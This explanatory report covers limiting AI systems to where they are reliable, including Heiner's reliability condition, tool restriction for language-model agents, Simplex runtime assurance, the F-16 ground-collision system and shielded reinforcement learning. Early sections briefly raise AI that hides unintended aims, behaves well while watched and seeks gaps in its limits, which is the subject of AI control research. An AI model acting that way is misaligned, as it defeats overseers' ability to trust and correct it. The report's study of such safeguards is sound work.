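# Limiting what AI systems may do where their competence is weak

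## Why fewer options can give better results

An AI system can be reliable in some situations and unreliable in others, and the difference is often hard to see from outside. A program that has handled ten thousand routine requests correctly may respond just as fluently to the first unusual one and get it wrong. Developers can improve the system, but they can also restrict it to a set sequence of steps, a short list of permitted actions, or conditions where it has a good record, and provide a safe fallback for when it reaches those limits. Engineers have built limits like these into aircraft, cooling plants, robots, driverless cars and medical software, and more recently into agents, programs that use a language model (a system trained to predict and produce text) to take actions such as running commands or changing a booking.

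*Competence* means how reliably a system picks the right action in a given kind of situation. It has to be judged separately for each kind, because a driver with twenty years on dry roads may have very little competence on ice, and an average over the two would describe neither. A *bound* is any limit on what a system may do that people set in advance and that is enforced by something other than the system's own choice in the moment. The speed limiter in a delivery van is a bound because it holds the van back however hard the driver presses the accelerator, but a speed-limit sign is not, because the driver can ignore it.

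Some bounds set a *fixed routine*, a sequence of steps that the system must follow. A washing machine, for example, soaks, washes, rinses and spins in a set order. Other bounds leave the order open but restrict the *action set*, the list of actions a system may take. A shop trainee's login might allow sales but not refunds. Bounds can also limit the *operating envelope*, the range of conditions in which a system may run, which the driverless-car industry calls the "operational design domain". A chairlift, for instance, runs only below a certain wind speed.

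A bounded system needs a *monitor*, a component that detects when the system has reached the limit of what it can handle. On a chairlift, this is a wind gauge. The *fallback* is what the system does next. For example, when the fire alarm sounds, an office lift travels to the ground floor and opens its doors. A fallback that passes the decision to a human is an *escalation*, as when a trainee calls the manager over to approve a refund. Nearly every bound will sometimes stop an action that would have been right. This is a *false block*, as when a bank refuses a genuine card payment because the customer is abroad.

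### Error and mistrust

The same restriction can guard against incompetence or bad intent. A shop may keep a trainee away from refunds because trainees get the sums wrong, or a cashier away from them because the manager suspects theft. The trainee's mistakes happen where the sums are hard, and last month's record is a fair guide to next month's. A thief's record is a less reliable guide, because a thief looks for gaps in the rules and behaves well while the manager is watching.

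For AI systems, the difference between error and hidden aims matters most in testing. If the worry is error, developers can measure how often the system goes wrong, find out where, and limit it there. If the worry is that the system hides aims its developers never intended, a clean record is much weaker evidence, and the limit has to hold against a system that is looking for a way around it. Research on that harder problem is called AI control, while the subject here is error.

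Advocates of deliberately bounded AI start from the pessimistic assumption that nobody will slow AI development much or work out in time how to make arbitrarily powerful systems safe. The remaining option, they say, is to build systems strong enough in one domain to deliver a good part of the benefits people hope for from superintelligence, but too weak in other respects to have huge effects that humans cannot interrupt. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as useful AI that already fits this description.

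The advocates are motivated largely by mistrust, and they want the limits to hold even against a system that schemes. Like engineers worried about error, they want a domain that people understand well, tight limits on effects outside it, and a way to stop the system in time. But the proposal goes further than a bound in the sense above, because it would restrict what a system is *able* to do as well as what it may do. That is probably its weak point. In medical research or safety-critical software, the abilities that help are hard to separate from those that harm, and the leading companies have shown more interest in general systems than in narrow ones.

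### Heiner's reliability condition

Taking options away cannot help an agent that always chooses well, because it could ignore the extra ones, and it can make results worse. Under what cybernetics calls the law of requisite variety, an agent needs at least as much variety in its behaviour as its surroundings have in theirs to hold its results steady. The economist Richard Langlois (1986) illustrates this in *Coherence and Flexibility* with a small game. The surroundings make one of three moves, the player answers with one of three, and the player scores 3 for a match and nothing for a mismatch. A player barred from one of the answers will sooner or later face a move it cannot match and score nothing.

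The law assumes that the player can tell which move it is facing. The economist Ronald Heiner dropped that assumption in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983). People misread situations, and even when they read one correctly, they sometimes pick the wrong response. Heiner argued that this gap between people's competence and the difficulty of their decisions explains why they follow rules of thumb and why their behaviour is regular enough for economists to predict.

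The formal argument compares an agent that can take a particular action with one that cannot. Let p be the probability that the action is right on a given occasion. Let r be the probability that the agent takes it when it is right, and w the probability that the agent takes it when it is wrong. The agent gains g if it takes the action when it is right and loses l if it takes it when it is wrong. Both are best measured against what the agent would have done otherwise.

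On any occasion, then, there is a probability p·r that the action is right and the agent takes it, which brings in g. There is a probability (1−p)·w that the action is wrong and the agent takes it anyway, which costs l. The expected value of having the action available is

p·r·g − (1−p)·w·l

and the action earns its place only if this comes out above zero. Move the second term to the other side, divide both sides by p, g and w, and the result is Heiner's reliability condition:

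r/w > (l/g) × (1−p)/p

The left side depends on how much more likely the agent is to take the action at the right time than at the wrong time. The right side depends on the stakes and on how often the right time arises. Langlois reports that Heiner calls these the reliability ratio and the tolerance limit, respectively.

The condition can be demanding. Suppose an office assistant program may delete files that it takes to be duplicates, and one file in ten is a duplicate (p = 0.1). Deleting a duplicate saves the owner 10 minutes of later confusion (g = 10), and deleting any other file means 50 minutes of reconstruction (l = 50). Then l/g is 5 and (1−p)/p is 9, so r/w has to exceed 45. If the program catches 90% of the duplicates (r = 0.9), it has to delete fewer than 2% of the files it should keep (w < 0.02).

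Now suppose w is 0.05. Out of 1,000 files, the program deletes 90 of the 100 duplicates, which saves 900 minutes. It also deletes 45 of the 900 files it should have left alone, which loses 2,250 minutes. Although the program treats 94.5% of the files correctly, the owner would be 1,350 minutes better off with one that could not delete anything.

Three changes could make it worthwhile to let the program delete files. The developers can make it more competent. The owner can limit deletion to situations where it is more likely to be correct, such as a downloads folder where half the files are duplicates. Deletion can also be made reversible by moving files to a recycle bin, so that a mistake takes 5 minutes to fix instead of 50.

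| Change | Ratio required | Ratio achieved | Minutes saved per 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0.9, w = 0.05) | 45 | 18 | −1,350 |
| Raise competence: w falls to 0.01 | 45 | 90 | +450 |
| Narrow the situations: p rises to 0.5 | 5 | 18 | +3,250 |
| Make errors reversible: l falls to 5 | 4.5 | 18 | +675 |

Only the first of these changes makes the program better at telling files apart. The large number in the third row calls for some caution, because it counts only the 1,000 files inside the folder, and the duplicates elsewhere remain.

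The factor (1−p)/p also explains why, as Heiner stressed, good repertoires leave out some helpful actions that are rarely needed. If only one file in a hundred were a duplicate, the required ratio would rise from 45 to 495. An excellent remedy for a rare emergency can therefore do net harm if the agent using it too often mistakes ordinary situations for emergencies.

Heiner was writing about human behaviour, and *Predictable Behavior in Financial Markets* (Kaen and Rosenman, 1986) reported some evidence for the hypothesis in those markets. This report goes a step further than Heiner by putting an AI system's error rates into the inequality.

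One extension of the theory adds a fourth answer to the matching game, which yields 2 whatever the surroundings do. A correct match yields 3, so a player who can match correctly more than two-thirds of the time should go on matching, and a less reliable player should choose the all-purpose answer. A good fallback is an answer of this kind, less productive than the right specialised action but tolerable almost everywhere. In a 1991 paper with Thomas Miceli, Langlois points out that the all-purpose action can also stand for spending resources to find out what the situation is, as when a robot can ask a person before it acts. The same paper cautions that more uncertainty does not always call for more routine. Heiner assumed that r falls as the surroundings grow more volatile. Depending on how fast it falls, flexibility can become the better choice again over some range of volatility.

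### Evidence from language-model agents

An agent acts mostly by calling tools, such as functions that search a log or filter a table. Shrinking its action set can therefore be as simple as deleting tools from a list. Researchers have tried this, and the results fit the inequality fairly well. Removing tools helps models that often pick the wrong one but does little for others.

*InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 open models on questions about tables of data, with 100 tools for answering them. Small models did best when they saw only a limited set of relevant tools, while large models did best with all 100. Limiting the tools this way requires knowing which ones are relevant, which is already part of solving the task. GitHub reported in November 2025 that its Copilot coding assistant succeeded on 2 to 5 percentage points more tasks after a change that cut the default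 tools from 40 to 13. The company also changed how the assistant finds its tools, so the shorter list may account for only part of the gain.

The benefit can disappear with stronger models. In *Eta Given Delta* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for software faults with access to system logs, a team chat and a project-planning tool. Removing the chat and the planning tool did not significantly change accuracy, but removing the logs as well lowered it noticeably. With only 25 runs per model in each configuration, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, this pattern would be expected if the models' w was already low for the tools they did not need.

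Fixing the steps in advance can help even when error rates are already low. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes an agent that handles alarms according to a written operating procedure. When a second agent carried out the checks in its own way, the system got 2.8% of 1,500 historical alarms wrong with one underlying model and 1.7% with another. When the checks were fixed in code, the error rates fell to 1.8% and 0.8%. Unlike the fixed code, the second agent sometimes measured something similar to what the procedure specified instead of the exact quantity, and sometimes reached the right conclusion but reported it incorrectly.

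Restriction can also lower accuracy. The largest model that K and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-120b, answered 94.0% of the hard questions correctly when it could write its own Python code and 69.6% when it had only the tools. On easy questions, the scores were 98.8% and 97.3%. The comparison probably favors free code slightly, because the researchers kept only questions on which Python programs by several other models agreed. Still, the loss on hard questions is large, and K and colleagues recommend the restriction mainly because free code can leak or corrupt sensitive data. *Agentic Performance at the Edge* (2026) describes the same tension in system design, saying that a model cannot resolve ambiguity when its action set is too narrow and that its errors cascade when the set is too broad.

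*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports tests of telling models to hold back, without an enforced bound, on open models such as Qwen3-14B. Instructing a model to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Firmer discouragement reduced the number of calls, but some of the lost calls were on hard tasks where the model needed the tool. Those tasks lost more accuracy per call saved than the easy ones. In Heiner's terms, the instruction lowered r, the chance of acting on the right occasions, along with w, the chance of acting on the wrong ones. A badly drawn bound can do the same, even if it is enforced. To improve results, a limit has to reduce action more on the wrong occasions than on the right ones.

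### When nobody knows the numbers

All of this assumes that somebody knows r, w and p. Usually nobody does, especially in situations that are new to the system, where a bound matters most.

Agents built on language models are harder to test because they do not always do the same thing twice. In *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), four agent set-ups that reasoned from scratch each time were inconsistent on 38% to 74% of repeated tasks. One successful trial is therefore weak evidence about r. Showing that w is low takes even more trials. To be 95% confident that w is below 0.02, a tester needs about 150 trials in which the action would be wrong and the system never takes it. If a mistake costs 5,000 instead of 50, w has to stay below 0.0002, which requires about 15,000 such trials. The results apply only to situations like those tested.

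Bookstaber and Langsam (1985), in *Predictable behavior*, objected that Heiner had treated p as a fact about the surroundings alone, when it should also depend on the agent's perception. The objection has some practical importance for AI, because a program identifies duplicates by which files look alike to it, and a new version will group them differently. An upgrade can therefore change p, r and w together, and figures measured on the old version may then be worthless.

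The inequality is therefore of little use for calculation in unfamiliar situations, but it can still help designers decide where to put their effort. The loss l is often the only quantity a designer can control without knowing much about the situation. An undo function, a delay before an action takes effect, or a cap on the sum at stake limits the damage from unforeseen mistakes. For the rest, it seems sensible to start with a tight bound, restrict the operating envelope to tested conditions, and widen it as evidence comes in.

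That evidence has to be collected deliberately, because once a bound blocks an action, nobody sees how the action would have turned out. A bound that is much too tight can therefore look like a complete success. One way to find the false blocks is to record what the system proposes and check a sample of the blocked proposals. The fallback also needs testing, because g and l are measured against it. For example, stopping immediately is a good fallback for a car on a quiet street but a dangerous one in the fast lane.

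Assessing a particular system means answering four questions. Does the bound limit the steps, the actions or the conditions? Who or what detects the edge, and how often does that detector miss it? What happens at the edge, and is that safe in the place where it happens? How many false blocks and how much delay does the arrangement cause, how much human attention does it take, and how much work does it prevent that the system could have done well?

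## Aircraft that hand control to a verified backup

In commercial aviation, developers have to show that an aircraft stays safe under every failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot show this for a complicated controller, because 95% confidence in such a rate would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers can avoid having to prove the complicated controller safe by letting it fly with a much simpler controller as a backup, and proving that the backup can take over in time.

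Handing control to a verified backup is a form of *runtime assurance*, so called because the checking happens while the system runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial led by a US Air Force researcher, describes several versions. The classic one is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered.

### How Simplex works

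A Simplex system has four parts. The main controller does the ordinary work and may be a neural network, an elaborate optimisation program or a human. The backup has a narrower job, such as braking or levelling the wings, and is simple enough to verify. A monitor looks for trouble ahead, and a switch determines whose command reaches the machine. Many times a second, they go through the same cycle:

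1. The main controller reads the state of the machine (its position, speed, heading and so on) and proposes a command.
2. The monitor runs a model of the machine one step forward to find the state this command would produce.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command on untouched. If it could not, the switch discards the command and the backup takes over.

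Engineers don't need to know where the main controller is competent, because it may operate in any situation from which the backup can recover the aircraft. The proof covers only the backup, the monitor and the switch, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, it gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. Unlike measured error rates, the guarantee still holds after an upgrade. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues warn against using it as an excuse to fly a controller in which nobody has any confidence.

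### The last recoverable moment

The monitor has to check whether the state is *recoverable*, meaning that the backup, starting from there, can keep the system safe indefinitely. If it waited for an actual violation, it would act too late. A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

When a vehicle only has to stop, school physics gives the distance it needs, which is v²/(2a) at speed v with maximum braking a. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applies this to a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and maximum braking of 1.6 metres per second squared. At top speed, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. The paper adds 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for anything that might stick out between two sensor beams, so the rover is recoverable only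 while the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. At half speed, the limit falls to 0.26 metres. The monitor rejects any command that would carry the rover past the limit within the next tenth of a second.

Aircraft are harder, because they cannot stop in mid-air and their equations are more complicated. Engineers can calculate a recoverable region in advance, which makes the in-flight check quick, but for complicated machines the calculation usually finds only part of the true region. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup in every cycle until the simulated aircraft reaches a state that is safe indefinitely, such as circling in clear air. This is often less restrictive, but it takes more computing, and errors in the model accumulate as the simulation runs further ahead.

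### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

A switch gives full control to either the main controller or the backup. A car that braked fully to correct every misjudgement would be unpleasant to ride in, and a system near the edge of its recoverable set can flip rapidly between the two controllers. A filter instead picks the command closest to the main controller's from all those that keep the system recoverable.

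To do this, the filter needs a measure of how much room is left. Let h(x) be a function of the state x that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. A permitted command u has to satisfy the *control barrier condition*:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes when the system is in state x and receives command u, and α is an increasing function, chosen by the engineer, with α(0) = 0. The condition allows h to shrink quickly far from the edge, only slowly close to it, and not at all at the edge, so the system never crosses it.

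Suppose a car is driving at speed v towards a wall a distance d away, and it can accelerate or brake by at most 1 metre per second squared. Then h = 2d − v² is positive as long as the car can still stop before the wall. If the commanded acceleration is u, then dh/dt = −2v(1+u). If the engineer chooses α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≤ h/(2v) − 1. The table shows what happens at 2 metres per second when the main controller's output stays at full acceleration.

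| Distance to wall | h | Filter | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 16 | allows full acceleration | allows full acceleration |
| 4 m | 4 | coasts | allows full acceleration |
| 3 m | 2 | brakes at half strength | allows full acceleration |
| 2 m | 0 | brakes fully | brakes fully |

The filter intervenes earlier and more gently, but it keeps the car slightly further from the limit, as Hobbs and colleagues also found when they simulated both methods on this problem. A filter also needs a function h that always leaves at least one permitted command, and such a function is hard to find for a complicated machine. When the limits are logical rules about a sequence of steps, engineers can compute a related filter called a shield.

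### The F-16's ground-collision system

In the autumn of 2014, F-16 fighters began carrying a Simplex system called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It guards a human pilot, who fills the role of the main controller instead of an AI. The pilot usually flies very well but occasionally loses consciousness.

Auto GCAS continuously computes the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now and compares it with a digital map of terrain heights. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the way is clear. The recovery is a fixed routine rather than the best escape computed for each situation. Engineers can verify a single manoeuvre in advance, it needs little computing power, and pilots recognise it from their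 training.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, told the student to recover when the jet was at 12,500 feet, then repeated the call twice. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

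The system acted that late by design. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. To avoid doing harm, Auto GCAS stays off during aerial refuelling, at speeds too low for the manoeuvre, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery. To avoid interfering, it stays off during landings, and the pilot can disable it or choose thinner safety buffers for low flying.

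Because pilots could turn the system off, the designers had a strong reason to avoid nuisance activations. During development, one pilot said that a single false fly-up, an automatic climb when no collision was coming, would probably lead pilots to switch it off. To find out how late a recovery should start, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then decided to count a recovery as nuisance-free if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare before the aircraft would scrape the ground.

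Heiner's condition allows a remedy for a rare emergency, such as Auto GCAS, only if it almost never activates by mistake. Fighter pilots fly low and fast on purpose, and very few of their dives would end in the ground. A false fly-up spoils the manoeuvre and may also prevent every later rescue in that aircraft. Waiting before taking control makes false fly-ups rarer, because an alert pilot will usually have pulled up by then and most pilots still diving need help.

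### Learned controllers and unproven backups

The same design works with a neural network in the pilot's place. The backup is often the greater difficulty, since there is no direct recipe for building one and proving it safe when a machine's dynamics are complicated. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop the requirement for a proven backup. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under computer control.)

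In their version, the main controller proposes a command and the backup extends it into a complete plan. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe indefinitely, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the last plan that passed. The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one, however badly the two controllers perform.

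The researchers tested this on simulated F-16s that started around a circle and had to cross it. The main controller sent every aircraft straight towards the far side, so they would have collided in the middle. The backup was a set of neural networks that advise pilots which way to turn, adapted from a collision-avoidance system that researchers had analysed mostly with two aircraft. The monitor required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

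| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks' advice alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both the networks alone and Black-Box Simplex were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft more than a mile apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly much straighter. This matters because a monitor could keep the aircraft safe simply by rejecting every new plan, which would leave them following their initial plan of flying in circles forever.

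The half-foot margin with 15 aircraft is less alarming than it looks, since the usual threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet. Simulation speed may be a bigger obstacle. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that rate, a computer handling 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds to check a one-minute plan, but the controllers chose a new command every two seconds.

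### Handing control back

In early Simplex designs, a main controller that had proposed an unrecoverable command stayed off until someone re-enabled it by hand. Phan and colleagues wanted their rover to continue its journey, so their Neural Simplex returns control to the main controller automatically. It does so only when the state is well inside the recoverable set, or when a simulation shows that the main controller would not trip the monitor again in the next several steps. Without these conditions, control could keep switching back and forth between the two controllers.

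The main controller, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), also learns from its failures. While the backup drives, the network keeps generating commands, but the rover does not carry them out. A program simulates what each command would have done, penalises those from which the rover could not have recovered, and updates the network.

In 10,000 simulated journeys among obstacles, the backup had to take over in 456. The researchers then ran the network without a backup from 1,000 starting points. After the updates, it reached the target 970 times, up from 865, and proposed an unrecoverable command 8 times, down from 100. The obstacles stood in the same places throughout, so the improvement might be smaller where they are arranged differently.

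A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The backup turns the pump off, because insulin can't be removed once it has been given. The researchers deliberately under-trained the network at first, and it proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs. It later did so in none.

Another experiment, on balancing a pole, compared two ways of correcting a network's unrecoverable actions. When the researchers replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement, it still proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs. When they penalised the original action instead, it proposed none. A bound that only replaces a learner's unsafe actions can therefore keep it safe without making it more competent.

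### Fewer unnecessary takeovers

If the monitor's recoverable set is smaller than the true one, the backup takes over when it does not need to. These false blocks lower performance, and two studies from 2026 were aimed at reducing them.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) use more than one backup in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path. One backup drove slowly and could recover from more situations, while the other drove faster and usually recovered sooner. The main controller keeps control as long as either backup could still recover. The monitor also uses a set of recoverable states that only has to hold for the upcoming bends, not for every possible bend.

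The researchers simulated 1,000 runs of each set-up with a deliberate steering fault. On average, the slow backup took over when the robot was 0.41 metres off the path, and the fast one at 0.39 metres. With both available, the robot could drift slightly further before the takeover, 0.44 metres on average, and it never strayed more than 1 metre.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) is about perception in driverless cars. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, checks a learned obstacle detector against a simple one based on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The simple detector provably finds any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. If the learned detector has missed a nearby obstacle, the car brakes to a stop. Because the simple detector does not take lanes into account, the car may also stop for an obstacle in the next lane.

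The new design lets the safety layer use the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. Safety standards normally forbid this because it brings unverified information into the verified part. With an undetected obstacle in the next lane, the car completed 7 of 10 simulated journeys under the new design and 1 of 10 under Perception Simplex. Neither version hit anything. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the unprotected system crashed in all ten runs, while both protected versions stopped every time.

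Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to borrow only from functions that neither feed the obstacle detector nor depend on it. Lane detection meets that condition, but it uses the same sensor data as the obstacle detector, so bad data could cause both to fail together. When both fail, the risk is, by their analysis, at least as high as under Perception Simplex, and generally higher. The case for borrowing therefore depends on how often the two fail together, which the experiments did not measure.

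### When the model or the sensors are wrong

A recoverable set is only as reliable as the model of the machine used to compute it. In a simulation by Jäger and colleagues that used the same equations as the monitor, looking 0.05 seconds ahead was enough to keep the robot within its 1-metre limit. With the same setting, the real robot strayed between 5 and 11 metres from the path.

When the robot looked half a second ahead, it stayed within the limit with only one backup. With both backups, it exceeded the limit on two of the three test curves, by up to 11 centimetres, because the larger permitted region left less room for errors in the model. With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds, every set-up stayed within 0.69 metres. The researchers had to find a safe margin by experiment. They then set the look-ahead to 0.6 seconds and had a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, steer the robot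 around an urban test track. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, with about one brief takeover per run, but there were only three runs.

Bad sensor data can make the backup dangerous. If the navigation system failed and Auto GCAS still used its data, the aircraft might roll upside down and pull towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its own subsystems before it acts. The guarantee for Synergistic Simplex also assumes working sensors. It covers only obstacles that stand still or move away from the car, so it excludes a pedestrian stepping into the road.

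A backup that handles one danger can create a second. For example, pulling up to avoid the ground may put an aircraft in the path of another aircraft. Engineers can build a single system that considers both dangers, but Hobbs and colleagues say this greatly increases cost and development time. Separate systems are easier to verify, but someone has to decide which takes precedence. One existing design deals with the most urgent danger first, even if avoiding a hill means crossing into forbidden airspace.

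Knowing the state is even harder when a general-purpose AI model interprets the scene. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use such models. The models would help to interpret the surroundings and plan, but would not control the machine directly. They would also have to output how uncertain their descriptions are, and "unknown" when they cannot identify what is there, so that the monitor does not treat a guess as a measurement.

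## A shield around a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, the program being trained is called an agent. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts (episodes), it adjusts its policy, the way it chooses an action in each situation, to increase its total reward. The agent has to try an action to learn the action's effects, and early in training it tries many bad ones. Developers can penalize accidents, but the agent must have an accident before it can learn from the penalty.

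*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to limit a learning agent's actions from the first training step. A program called a *shield* computes in advance which actions are safe in each state and blocks all others. It serves the same purpose for systems that move in separate steps as a recoverable set and a backup controller serve for an aircraft, which moves continuously.

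### From a rule to a list of safe actions

Building a shield takes four steps:

1. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. In this notation, G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) requires the level in a tank to stay below 100 litres at all times.
2. They build an abstract model of the environment, which leaves out everything that has no bearing on the rule.
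3. A computer treats the model as a *safety game*. The agent picks an action, the environment picks any response that the model permits, and the agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The computer finds all the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.
4. In each of these states, the shield removes every action that could lead out of the set.

A car at distance d from a wall drives toward it at a whole-number speed v. At each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 and moves forward by the new speed. The rule is G(d ≥ 0), so the car may stop at the wall but not go through it. If the car brakes at every step from speed v, it travels (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 = v(v−1)/2 further before it stops, so it can stop in time if d ≥ v(v−1)/2.

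A computer can find the same set without the formula by working backwards from the crashes. It first marks the states in which every action causes an immediate crash. At speed 3, these are distances 0 and 1, because even braking moves the car by 2. Next it marks the states in which every action leads to a crash or to a marked state, which adds distance 2 at speed 3. It repeats this step until a round adds no states.

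Suppose the car is at v = 3 and d = 7. Accelerating would take it to speed 4 at distance 3, where it would need 6 to stop, so the shield blocks that. Holding would take it to speed 3 at distance 4, where it would need 3, and braking would take it to speed 2 at distance 5, where it would need only 1, so the shield allows both. If the car were at v = 3 and d = 5 instead, holding would leave a distance of 2 when it needs 3, so the shield would allow only braking.

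| Distance at speed 3 | Brake | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 6 to 9 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| 3 to 5 | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| 0 to 2 | too late | too late | too late |

Alshiekh and colleagues work through the case of a 100-litre hot-water tank, whose environment, unlike the car's, can behave unpredictably. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with nobody drawing water would add 6 litres.

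Somebody may well be drawing water at that moment, in which case opening the valve at 94 litres would have been fine and the block was a false one. But Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield blocks an action only if the rule could then be broken in some environment that fits the model, so reducing false blocks requires a more precise model.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

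A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe, much as a rule check on a language model's tool calls does.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, compares preemptive and post-posed shields. Preemptive shields leave the final decision with the learning algorithm. Several common algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, but a preemptive shield can be hard to add to an algorithm without such a version. Post-posed shields are easier to add and even work on an agent that has finished training. However, when a post-posed shield replaces an action, the agent sees the result of an action it didn't propose, which can interfere with learning.

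Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to train the agent when the shield replaces its proposed action. The agent can receive a penalty for the action it proposed, or it can receive the reward that the replacement earned, as if its proposal had earned it. They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. With three entries, the agent can learn about up to four actions in a single step.

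### Faster learning in small worlds

The researchers tested shields in five simulated settings.

| Task | What the shield prevented | Time to compute it | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | crashes, and more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | faster |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | crashes | 0.6 seconds | best route found only with a shield |
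| Car driving around a block | hitting a wall | 2 seconds | faster |
| Submarine in the Atari game Seaquest | running out of oxygen, or surfacing too early | not given | none |
| Water tank | overflow, running dry, rapid switching | under 1 second | same result, much sooner |

The car never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. On the 9×9 grid, the unshielded robot that was given a large penalty instead never reached the best score. The form of the shield also mattered. On the larger grid, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best route.

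The gain in speed is plausible, since a shielded agent spends its episodes on behaviour that might be worth learning. The paper shows the gain in learning curves but gives no figure for how much time a shield saves. The conditions were also favourable: the models of the two grids were exact, and in Seaquest the shield read the oxygen level directly from the simulator while the agent had only the screen image.

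### Masks and average limits

*Action masking* is a simpler technique related to shielding. It removes currently invalid actions, such as illegal moves in a board game, by setting their probability to zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) found that masking continued to work well as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents that were instead penalized for invalid actions sometimes struggled to find even their first reward.

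*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) gives one reason training without a mask goes wrong. When a neural network learns that an action is invalid in the states it has visited, it also lowers the probability of that action in unvisited states, where the action may be valid. For example, an agent punished for trying locked doors could become less likely to try unlocked doors it has not yet reached.

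A plain mask checks only whether an action causes a crash on the next move. At v = 3 and d = 5, none of the car's three actions does, so the mask would allow all of them, even though two make a later crash unavoidable.

Developers can also put the limit into the training objective. Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment as a *Markov decision process*, a set of states and actions with the probability of each next state. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost C, such as 1 for every crash, and a limit L. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), training looks for the policy π with the highest reward among those that satisfy

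E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ L

where E is the average over everything that might happen under π, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later costs less weight. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) limits the long-run average cost instead.

Both limit an average, so they permit single violations. If the limit is 0.01 crashes per journey, a car that crashes in ten journeys out of 1,000 complies. Limiting the average is reasonable for energy use or wear, where only the total counts, but hardly for collisions. The limit also applies to the policy that training is meant to produce, so the agent may exceed it during training. Many of these methods turn the cost into an adjustable penalty, and Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such methods cannot provably guarantee safety at any time. Their large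 advantage over a shield is that nobody has to supply a model of the environment.

### When the model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method. If the environment ever does something that the model rules out, then under their construction the agent has won the game, and the shield allows every action from then on. A designer could at least use that event as an alarm and trigger a fallback, since it proves that the model is wrong.

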